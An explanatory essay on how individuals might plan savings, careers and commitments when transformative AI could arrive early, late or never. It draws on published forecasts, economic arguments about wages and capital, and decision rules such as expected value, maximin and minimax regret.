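# Personal planning when nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive

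## Why a personal plan cannot rest on one arrival date

Personal planning for transformative AI means deciding how much to save, what to study and which commitments to make when AI may remake the economy in a few years, in several decades, or not within one's lifetime. Pensions, degrees and mortgages all depend on a guess that wages, careers and money will work roughly as they do now for the next thirty years. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether that guess still holds, and the disagreement has begun to affect what they do with their pay.

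Nate Soares, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, has stopped saving for retirement. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which Soares said he still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google but has paid nothing into it for ten years. When the host asked about the odds, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point."

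Elon Musk also sees no use in such savings, but because he expects abundance rather than the extinction Soares expects. "Saving money for the distant future is pointless," Musk wrote on X on 29 October 2026, citing the coming of "super intelligent abundance". In January he had told a podcast audience that retirement savings would be irrelevant if his predictions came true, but he gave no date, according to *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026). Musk could spend $100 million a day for twenty years without exhausting his fortune, according to *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money* (Landymore, 2026), so he would barely notice the financial effect of a wrong forecast. A nurse who stopped saving at 40 because of the same forecast would be short of retirement money at 67 if the abundance had not arrived.

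*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before. Economists would expect this fear to raise saving, since people who expect to lose income have a reason to save while they still earn it. *Threats of AI?* (Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi) found this pattern in Luxembourg, where workers who saw more technological risk to their jobs paid more into voluntary pension plans. Workers in less stable positions accounted for most of the effect.

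American survey evidence points the other way. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, 2026), Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year. They suspect that some of these workers were already short of money. Their definition of the saving rate also excludes investing, so a worker who planned to put more pay into shares and less into a bank account could count as saving less.

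People who expect powerful AI soon behave quite differently from one another. *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked who had given up saving now that AI was forecast to arrive sooner. One commenter replied that they were trying to be more careful with money, and that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%". A column in the Greek newspaper To Vima quotes Sheridan Clayborne, who works among AI start-ups, calling this "the last chance to build generational wealth".

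### The terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doing most paid work. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when it will arrive. In everyday talk people give a timeline as a single year, such as 2032, but that year summarizes something like "20% before 2030, 30% during the 2030s, 50% later or never".

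A life insurer faces ordinary risk. It doesn't know when a given customer will die, but it can use mortality tables to estimate how many 40-year-olds will die in a year. Nobody has such a table for the arrival of transformative AI. Informed people disagree about the probabilities and about which model should be used to calculate them. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty.

A planner who cannot settle on probabilities can still list several possible futures and ask how each plan would turn out in each of them. A plan's regret in a given future is the best result any available plan would have produced, minus the result of the chosen plan. If the best plan was steady saving, which would have left someone with $400,000 at 65, and the plan they chose leaves them with $100,000, their regret is $300,000, however they feel about it. The steady saver can also have regret. If AI makes everyone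 rich in 2035, that regret is the free time and travel they gave up to build a fund they didn't need. A robust plan does acceptably well in most of the futures considered, though it may not be the best plan in any of them.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the earliest forecasts. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028. Such AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group expects an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human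 researchers working without AI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, reports a survey run between 20 April and 11 May. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events. They forecast when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

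Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The institute asked how likely that was before asking for the year, and the median answer was 80%. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of agreement before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional estimate of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

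Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gives a forecast that falls between those of the two groups and overlaps much of both. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He defines the threshold as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

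These three forecasts describe different events, so differing definitions explain part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. Most of the disagreement is real, though, because the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard for quality than the panel does but expects AI to meet it decades sooner. Ord's threshold concerns effects on the world, which could come some years after the capability.

None of the three gives the date at which a particular person's wages fall. Under the panel's definition, the system may cost up to five times as much as the worker it outperforms, so an employer would have little reason to replace the worker as soon as the system qualified. The definition also excludes physical work, which makes it less useful to an electrician than to an accountant. Statements from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, show how far apart the two dates can be. Its chief executive,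 Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Job losses can also come first. Ord imagines a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2035, after weaker systems have already pushed unemployment into double digits. For someone in that world, the date that matters is the date of displacement, when AI takes their job or most of its pay, and it comes before the forecast arrival of transformative AI.

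### The case for a broad timeline

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues from the disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive. Capable people from several fields have looked at the evidence and all moved their dates earlier as it came in, but they still differ by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that hardly any of those who disagree could understand the question better. That belief is hard to defend in a dispute between equals, because the other side turns out to be right about half the time.

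Giving some weight to both forecasts widens the range of dates a person has to take seriously, even if they trust one much more than the other. Suppose someone trusts the AI Futures Project four times as much as the expert panel, and set aside the difference in definitions. The panel gives about an 80% chance that its milestone won't be reached by 2039. One fifth of that is 16%, so this person should put at least a 16% chance on no such AI by 2039, even if the AI Futures Project ruled that out completely. Someone who instead trusts the panel four times as much should still put at least a 7 to 13% chance on such AI arriving before 2028.

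Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are broad, which quoting a single year hides. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom most people would place firmly in the early camp. In the distribution Ord discusses, which predates the November update, Kokotajlo's single likeliest year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years off. Ord also cites leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI gathered in 2023. In every one, the chance of arrival took at least fifty years to rise from 10% to 90%.

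Ord's warning about planning follows from the shape of these curves. Dividing Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, Ord gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who counted on it would be wrong about two times in three. Suppose a 45-year-old does this and spends their savings so that they run out in January 2033, when that term ends. There is a 37% chance that AI comes later, leaving them about 52 with no savings. If it comes sooner, which has a 28% chance, they won't have finished what they meant to do first. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which changes the percentages, but planning around a single date is still unreliable.

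Ord also rejects two easier approaches. One is to pick whichever credible date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, but he thinks it will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude responses remain.

He wrote for people who work on making the arrival of AI go well, and part of his advice concerns a whole community, which can put some members on projects for early AI and others on projects for late AI. One person can split their savings between a cash reserve and a pension, but can hardly spend their thirties both in medical school and out of it. The case for a broad timeline therefore applies fully to private life, while the advice to spread one's bets applies only partly.

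### Whether new evidence justifies a narrower one

The disagreement between the panel and the AI Futures Project should carry less weight because the project had evidence that the panel did not. After the panel's spring survey and before the project's November update, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR added that it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

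Forecasters had been arguing about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further. Forecasts of an early arrival depend heavily on this loop, and a measured speed-up is direct evidence that it has started. Lifland and colleagues ran several simple extrapolations alongside their main model, and these placed the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

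The panel's record on a nearer question gives their side some further support. Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task, measured in skilled human time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, or 3 hours and 24 minutes. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. That was already close to the year-end forecast, so the experts may have underestimated progress by 2050 as well.

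This is a good reason to move probability towards the early years, as anyone still planning on last spring's numbers should, but a weaker reason to drop the later ones. The estimate concerns a single company and has a wide margin, and the extrapolations use overlapping data, so their agreement counts for less than it seems. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the same forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Even someone who accepts every number in the update faces a 35 to 65% chance that 2028 begins without AI that beats the top experts, and has no estimate of what happens to salaries once such AI exists.

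### Two opposite mistakes

A plan built on one date can fail if transformative AI arrives later or earlier than expected. Someone who expects it early may stop paying into a pension, leave a degree unfinished, put off having children, or borrow on the assumption that debts won't matter, and then still have rent to pay in the 2040s. Much of this damage builds up gradually and is easy to miss. A missed year of pension contributions costs little at first but a good deal more after decades of lost growth, and biology limits how long some choices, such as having children, can be postponed.

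Someone may be unprepared for AI that arrives early. They may have taken on a mortgage that needs two full salaries for 25 years, spent years training for a six-year qualification in an occupation that stops hiring in the fourth year, or put nearly all their wealth in an account they cannot touch before 60. The resulting damage can come within months of losing a job, when many people in the same line of work are competing for the same new jobs.

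Guarding against one of these mistakes often means accepting more risk of the other. Money spent at 35 because time may be short won't be available at 70, and money locked away until 70 can't cover the rent during a year without work at 38. The harm from each mistake also varies from person to person. A 28-year-old with no savings and a 58-year-old with a paid-off house could agree on every probability in this section and still have good reason to worry about different mistakes.

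## Listing the futures in which your choices matter

A timeline covers only the date when transformative AI arrives, and two people who lose their jobs on the same date can end up in very different positions. Suppose AI replaces two accountants in 2031. One lives in a country that pays displaced workers most of their old salary for as long as they need it. The other gets six months of unemployment benefit and then must live on savings. Those savings might go further because AI has made most goods cheap, or they might be worthless because a new government no longer honours old accounts.

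A useful list of futures therefore combines the date with what happens to wages, property and public support. Three possibilities for each of the four would give 81 combinations, and most of them would call for the same preparations. Four futures cover most personal decisions:

| Future | What happens to pay | What people live on |
|---|---|---|
| Early without support | Pay collapses within about five years | Little replaces it, so people depend on what they own |
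| Early, savings irrelevant | Pay stops mattering within about five years | Everyone shares in plenty, or humanity is extinct |
| Gradual | Occupations decline one after another over about fifteen years | Wages from whatever work remains, with savings and benefits between jobs |
| Late | Working life stays broadly normal for forty years | Wages, then pensions, much as now |

When deciding how much to save, you can treat extinction and shared plenty as one future, because nobody lives on a pension in either. The difference matters for other decisions, such as whether to quit smoking. A smoker has a strong reason to quit if plenty will include far better medicine, and a weaker one if everyone will be dead in five years.

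Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, divides the future only by when artificial general intelligence arrives. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he described three scenarios, ranging from arrival by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He wants to help people decide when their work on AI's risks will do the most good, and dates are enough for that. A household also needs to know whether it could pay the rent after an early arrival, so the list above has two early futures.

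A timeline can be converted into probabilities for the futures on the list. The earlier example put 20% on transformative AI arriving before 2030, 30% on the 2030s and 50% on later or never. Counting from December 2026, an early future has to unfold by the end of 2031. If pay lags two years behind the technology, AI would have to arrive before 2030 to meet that deadline, so the two early futures share 20%. How to divide that 20% depends on politics, ownership and whether people can control AI, which the timeline doesn't cover. Someone with no view might put 10% on each. Arrivals in the 2030s go to "Gradual" and everything later to "Late", but AI that falls short of transformative can still eliminate occupations, so this person might move 10 points from "Late" to "Gradual". That leaves 10% on each early future and 40% on each of the others.

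Which category an arrival date falls into depends on your age. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, today's 50-year-old will be retired, so for them it counts as "Late". Today's 22-year-old will be 46, with twenty years of work left, and should plan for a version of "Gradual" that starts later. Readers who distrust the percentages can still use the list without them.

### Kaufman's argument

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, gives a reason to ignore some futures however likely they are. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he wrote that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He took this into account at work but mostly ignored it in his personal planning. He saved for retirement, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, and looked at historical returns and utility prices when deciding to buy more solar panels.

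He reasons that most scenarios with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad. "If we all become rich, or dead," it will hardly matter how wisely he saved, invested or brought up his children. His private decisions matter most if AI turns out to be no more transformative than the internet, so he prepares mainly for that.

To compare the average results of plans A and B, you subtract B's result from A's in each future, multiply the difference by that future's probability, and add up the products. A future in which both plans give the same result adds zero, whether its probability is 5% or 95%, so leaving it out doesn't change the total.

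Suppose someone puts 50% on "Early, savings irrelevant", 10% on "Early without support", 15% on "Gradual" and 25% on "Late". If a choice makes no difference in the first future, only the other three should affect it, with weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. "Late" therefore makes up half of the cases in which the choice matters, though it has only a 25% chance of happening. This supports Kaufman's decision to keep saving. But if he prepares for "Late" alone, he leaves out the other half of those cases, in which AI is a very big deal and people are neither all rich nor all dead.

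The argument also overlooks the years before AI arrives. Someone who puts $500 a month into a pension for five years gives up $30,000 of spending, and if savings then become irrelevant, they get nothing for it. Spending the money would have been better in that future, so the difference between the two plans isn't zero. In the LessWrong discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one participant makes the same point about money that may soon be worthless, writing that "if you don't spend it soon, you can't take it with you," but isn't sure whether that is a good enough reason to take a trip to Italy.

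How much this matters depends on the size of the sacrifice. Kaufman's approximation is close enough for a well-paid worker who would hardly notice the missing $500. It is a poor guide for someone thinking of spending those five years in a job they hate, or of putting off having a child, because either plan could use up all the time they have.

Kaufman makes some exceptions that fit these objections. He is a little more willing to put up with trouble in his wrists and other joints, and to delay treatment that would be uncomfortable now but help later, because medicine may advance faster than it used to. He suspects that installing solar panels was a mistake because the money would be more useful if he could still move it, and he might prefer renting if he didn't already own a home. If his children were older, he would think hard about how AI might affect the fields that interested them. His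 doubts about solar panels and home ownership make sense only if money still matters after AI has changed a great deal, as it does in "Early without support" and "Gradual".

### When capital decides who prospers

Some economists expect savings to matter more after AI than before. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) start from how labour and capital have depended on each other. Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, factories and computers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Similarly, as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, and the workers needed to use it earned more. This limited how far income from capital could pull ahead of wages.

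Robots that can use the hammers remove that limit. Extra capital stays productive without extra workers, and the share of income that goes to owners rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel argue that unless governments redistribute heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who save and invest the most.

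In an invented example, a household has a $200,000 fund. At a 4% return, the fund yields $8,000 a year, too little to live on in a rich country. If the return on capital rose to 15%, it would yield $30,000. A neighbour who had spent the same amount because AI was coming would have no income from capital and no wages either. Kaufman's argument fails in this case because earlier saving determines which of the two can pay their bills.

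Many people have nothing that would help them in this way. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Among the poorest half, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually a home. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to profit from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and much of its value may come from being near other people and their jobs. It still provides somewhere to live. Shares are better suited to profit, but Trammell and Patel say their prices may fall even as dividends rise. A displaced worker who had to sell in the first year could therefore lose money on shares that would have paid off in the long run.

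In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but they expect most people to become far better off. They point out that people also earn from investments. The three founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The 42% without shares would still need public support or some other income.

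The case for building up capital depends on existing property claims surviving. People might lose control of AI, or a war might destroy what they own. Whoever controls the most powerful systems might distribute resources by some other rule, such as equal shares or personal loyalty. And if the world became rich enough, a small public income might buy everything most people want, so that private savings added little. These possibilities belong to "Early, savings irrelevant", while Trammell and Patel's argument without redistribution belongs to "Early without support". No evidence settles which would follow an early arrival, so a planner has to keep both futures on the list.

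### Why pay can rise before it falls

Gradual automation can increase demand for an occupation for years before reducing it, so everyone's pay need not decline slowly. The best-known case is the American bank teller. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that cash machines cut the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43% more of them in urban areas. The remaining tellers counted less cash and spent more time selling financial products, especially to small businesses.

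These numbers don't quite add up to a rise in jobs. With thirteen tellers per branch instead of twenty, and 43% more branches, there would be about 7% fewer urban tellers. The new branches made up for most of the lost work, but something else must explain why the national total did not fall. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts that total at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010.

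Online banking then removed much of the need for branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, about as many as in 1970. Someone who became a teller in 1990 had nearly two decades before employment peaked in 2008, while someone who started in 2010 saw more than two in five teller jobs disappear within fifteen years.

The history of bank tellers is better evidence about jobs than about pay. Bessen argues that tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable but gives no figures for their wages. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* covers newer roles that grew out of teller work. These roles paid nearly $70,000 a year when they first appeared in the early 2010s, but their pay has since fallen to around $52,000.

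Weavers are a clearer case of rising pay. Bessen reports that power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the number of factory weavers grew. Late in the century, their pay rose sharply compared with other workers', as the skill of minding several looms at once became more valuable. But Bessen notes that factory wages had stagnated for decades before training became standardized, so a worker who joined early could have waited most of a career for the rise.

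Pay rises in this way only if customers want much more of the product when it gets cheaper and people are still needed for part of the work. As an example of demand that doesn't grow, Todd says in 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* that he won't file his taxes more often just because AI has made an accountant cheaper. Radiologists are an example of workers who are still needed. Todd told Qureshi that they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that reads scans raises their productivity by perhaps 20 or 30%, and hospitals have kept hiring them at high pay.

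Even a growing occupation can pay less if technology makes it easier to enter. Todd writes that ride-hailing apps roughly tripled the number of taxi drivers and cut their pay by about 20%. A planner who sees vacancies increasing in an occupation therefore can't assume that pay will rise or that the vacancies will last.

### The difference between 99% and 100%

Todd thinks the whole workforce could follow the tellers' path, and supports this with Epoch AI's GATE model. In the run he describes, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold by about 2037, then crash to zero once AI takes over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely.

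*GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, states that the current version cannot model wages, prices or interest rates. But in an earlier article, 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, Todd labels the curve as the marginal product of human labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker. Competition between employers tends to push pay towards that amount, but bargaining power, licensing rules and taxes can keep pay above or below it. The curve is therefore only a rough guide to what a worker would earn.

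It rises because GATE's tasks are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. *GATE* combines them with the formula T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI perform together, T is the total labour available to the economy, and ρ is negative. The further ρ is below zero, the more the scarcest tasks limit the total.

The formula becomes simple if ρ is −1 and AI can perform every automated task in unlimited quantity. If AI can do a fraction f of tasks and people move into the remaining ones, each worker adds 1/(1 − f)² times as much to T as before. The multiple is 4 when AI can do half of the tasks, 100 at 90%, and 10,000 at 99%. These figures are upper limits, because AI is never unlimited and production also needs machines and land, but they show why the last human tasks become so valuable. At 100%, no task needs a person, so an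 extra worker adds only what one more copy of the AI would add, and an employer has no reason to pay more than the cost of running that copy.

The gains also depend on *GATE*'s default assumption that workers move instantly and without cost from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Users can instead assume that people can only ever do the task they started with. Under that assumption, with half of tasks automated and the same ρ, workers in the surviving tasks still add 4 times as much as before, while those in the automated tasks add almost nothing. Real workers fall between these extremes, since a displaced bookkeeper may need two years of training or have to move to another city. Average pay could therefore rise for a decade even if a particular bookkeeper's pay collapsed in the first year.

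Epoch AI doesn't want people to use the model's numbers as forecasts. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), the group says that under the default settings, the simulated world immediately devotes an unrealistic 20% of its output to developing AI. The model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so the crash to zero isn't evidence that AI will reach that point. In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends using the model to study the general shape of events. A planner can use that shape, a rise followed by a possible collapse, without relying on the 2037 date or the tenfold increase.

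It isn't even certain what path wages would follow as automation spreads. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example in which production could continue without workers, yet people and machines still make each other somewhat more productive. With enough capital, pay stays high even though workers receive only a small share of total income. Pay could also fall well before AI can do every task. If automation spreads faster than firms can build factories and equipment, displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs and labour is no longer scarce.

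The hopeful case for 99% automation rests partly on the history of farming. Todd says almost everyone once worked on the land, while only a couple of per cent do in rich countries now, and incomes there are about 100 times higher. Former farm workers could move into a huge range of tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI leaves only 1% of tasks, the whole workforce will have to do those, and Todd doubts there will be enough demand for work that people want a human to do, such as art.

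Nobody can tell in advance whether that last 1% will survive. Pay can grow quickly both in a long "Gradual" future and in the last good years before a collapse, so a pay rise alone is no reason to drop "Early without support" from the list.

### Striking out futures

For a single decision, a planner can write down roughly how each available plan would turn out in all four futures, covering the years before and after AI arrives. They can then cross out any future in which the plans turn out about equally well. A future in which the results differ stays on the list at this stage even if it is unlikely, because a large difference can outweigh a low probability. If a result depends on something not specified in a future, such as whether share prices have fallen, the planner can split that future in two.

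Suppose a 38-year-old has $10,000 to save and can choose between a pension locked until 60 and an ordinary savings account. In "Early, savings irrelevant" they would never need either, so that future doesn't affect the choice. The savings account is better in "Early without support", because they would need money for rent and couldn't withdraw the pension until 60. The pension is better in "Late", because of tax relief and perhaps an employer contribution. In "Gradual" the answer depends on whether their occupation declines before they turn 60 and how long they would need to retrain, so it is worth splitting that future into one with an early decline and one with a late decline.

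If the same person is choosing between the pension and three months of travel, "Early, savings irrelevant" has to go back on the list. In that future the pension money is wasted, but they would still have had the trip.

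## Choosing a rule for comparing plans

Crossing out futures simplifies a decision but rarely settles it. Among the remaining futures, one plan usually does better if AI arrives early and another if it arrives late, so the planner must weigh a gain in one future against a loss in the other. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this, which require different information and can lead to different choices.

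A small invented example is enough to compare them, with the four futures reduced to "early" and "late". Each score sums up how well a person's life goes under a plan, both before and after AI arrives.

| Plan | AI early | AI late |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore AI | 40 | 100 |
| Bet everything on early | 70 | 40 |
| Middle | 60 | 90 |

Someone who ignores AI locks their savings in a pension and trains for a forty-year career. Someone who bets everything on AI arriving early does neither. The middle plan includes some pension saving and some training.

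The economist Charles Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on one preliminary step, which is to discard any plan if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. This step eliminates none of the plans here, because each plan beats each of the others in one of the two futures.

### What each rule needs

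A plan's expected value is its average score across possible futures, weighted by each future's probability. If w(c, s) is the score of plan c in future s, and p(s) is that future's probability, the planner chooses the plan with the largest Σ p(s) × w(c, s). This rule requires a probability for every future and a scale on which equal differences in score have equal value, so that going from 40 to 60 is worth as much as going from 70 to 90.

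If p is the chance of early arrival, the averages are 100 − 60p for ignoring AI, 40 + 30p for betting everything and 90 − 30p for the middle plan. At even odds, they are 70, 55 and 75. The middle plan has the highest average when p is between 1/3 and 5/6. Ignoring AI is best when p is lower than that, and betting everything is best when p is higher.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, a rule for people who have no probabilities to use. The planner chooses the plan whose worst possible score is highest. In symbols, they maximize min over s of w(c, s). They need a list of futures and a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. The middle plan has a worst score of 60 and the other two have worst scores of 40, so they would choose the middle plan.

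Minimax regret is usually named after another statistician, Leonard Savage, although Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gave Wald most of the credit for the idea. The regret of plan c in future s is max over d of w(d, s), minus w(c, s), where d runs through all the available plans. The planner finds each plan's largest regret and chooses the plan for which it is smallest. The best available score is 70 if AI is early and 100 if it is late. Ignoring AI therefore has regrets of 30 and 0, betting everything has 0 and 60, and the middle plan has 10 and 10. The middle plan's largest regret is the smallest of the three, so the planner again chooses the middle plan. The planner needs no probabilities, but must be able to measure differences between scores and must list every plan, since each plan is compared with the best one in each future.

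Robert Lempert and colleagues, many of them at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision-making for problems such as water supply and climate policy. An analyst tests a candidate plan in many simulated futures, looks for what the failures have in common, and then changes the plan or designs a new one. In one common version, the analyst counts the futures in which w(c, s) reaches some acceptable level t and prefers the plan with the highest count. If t is 50, only the middle plan is acceptable in both futures. If t is 65, each of the three plans is acceptable in one future, so they tie. The analyst therefore needs a standard for what is acceptable, as well as many futures and plans to test.

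Lempert and colleagues also reverse the usual order of settling on probabilities and then choosing a plan. The analyst works out which probabilities would make each plan the best, then asks whether anyone could reasonably hold them. The range from 1/3 to 5/6 is a result of this kind. A household can calculate such a range by hand, and it is often more useful than the final ranking.

### When the worst case misleads

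Maximin leads to odd choices when one future is bad whatever the person does. For example, a future in which AI kills everyone within a few years might score 5 points under "ignore AI", 8 under "bet everything" and 6 under "middle". These become each plan's worst score, so maximin picks "bet everything" by two points, even though it scores 50 points less than the middle plan if AI is late. The regrets in the new future are only 3, 0 and 2, so the middle plan stays ahead under minimax regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as a main reason why planners of power stations and flood defences prefer to compare regrets.

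Income unrelated to the decision can have the same effect. Suppose the person in the original table learns of a state pension that will add 50 points to every plan if AI is late and nothing if it is early. The early and late scores are now 40 and 150 for ignoring AI, 70 and 90 for betting everything, and 60 and 140 for the middle plan. The highest worst score is 70, so maximin now favours betting everything. The regrets haven't changed, because the pension adds the same amount to every plan.

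Savage's own objection was that maximin can ignore evidence. In his example, a person about to climb a ladder wonders if it is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit of welfare. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it isn't. Under maximin the person buys a new ladder, which is sensible, but they would still buy one after the old ladder had passed every test. Suppose a test misses 5% of defects. If the ladder is defective, someone who relies on the test loses 1.45 on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 1 from buying a new one. The same is true of any imperfect test.

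The regret is 2 for throwing away a sound ladder and 9 for climbing a defective one. If the test also rejects 5% of sound ladders, following it gives an expected regret of at most 0.45, well below 2, so a person applying minimax regret uses the test. This matters to anyone who hopes to change plans as evidence about AI comes in. But minimax regret doesn't always have this advantage over maximin. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) constructed a case in which minimax regret has the fault that Savage complained of and maximin does not.

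Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on problems with three plans and two equally likely futures, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret led to 0.329. A planner who knew the odds and minimized the average cost would average 0.325. In problems this small, a person who uses minimax regret does almost as well as one who knows the probabilities.

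### How an extra plan can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice can depend on a plan the person doesn't intend to follow. Suppose someone adds to the original table a reckless plan to borrow as much as possible, cash in their pension and invest everything in companies that would profit from early AI. The plan scores 125 if AI arrives early and 0 if it arrives late.

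| Plan | Largest regret, three plans | Largest regret, reckless plan added |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore AI | 30 | 85 |
| Bet everything on early | 60 | 60 |
| Middle | 10 | 65 |
| Reckless | – | 100 |

The plan with the smallest figure is now betting everything, although the three original plans score the same as before. The best score in the early future has risen from 70 to 125, so the middle plan now falls 65 short of it. The ranking changes once the reckless plan's early score passes 120. A small revision to someone's guess about a plan they had dismissed could therefore move them from one serious plan to another.

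The reckless plan has the highest expected value if the chance of early arrival is above about 58%, though few people would accept a score of 0 for it. The choice it leads to, betting everything, is harder to defend. Once the reckless plan is available, either it or the middle plan has a higher expected value than betting everything, whatever the probability of early arrival.

Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. He thought it very serious that removing an undesirable option could change the choice among the others, which violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary add that comparing plans two at a time by their largest regret can produce a cycle in which each plan is preferred to the next and the last is preferred to the first. They worry about firms that submit a project only to influence which of their other projects a government will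 choose. A person who badly wants to leave their job can skew their own choice in the same way by adding one extravagant plan to the list.

Any rule that doesn't use probabilities has a fault like this. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms, or conditions of consistency, acts as if they were maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. Later authors proved similar results from other axioms. Anderson and Zachary conclude that a person who follows a rule without probabilities will sometimes violate a condition that seems reasonable for a rational decision.

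Stoye (2011) traces the difference between minimax regret and maximin to von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, which only minimax regret satisfies. Independence requires roughly that combining every plan with the same unrelated prospect shouldn't change the choice. Maximin fails this test, much as it failed with the state pension. In a companion paper, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye treats dependence on the menu as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the person has no single set of probabilities in mind. On that view, we should expect the reversal in the table from somebody who doesn't know how likely early AI is.

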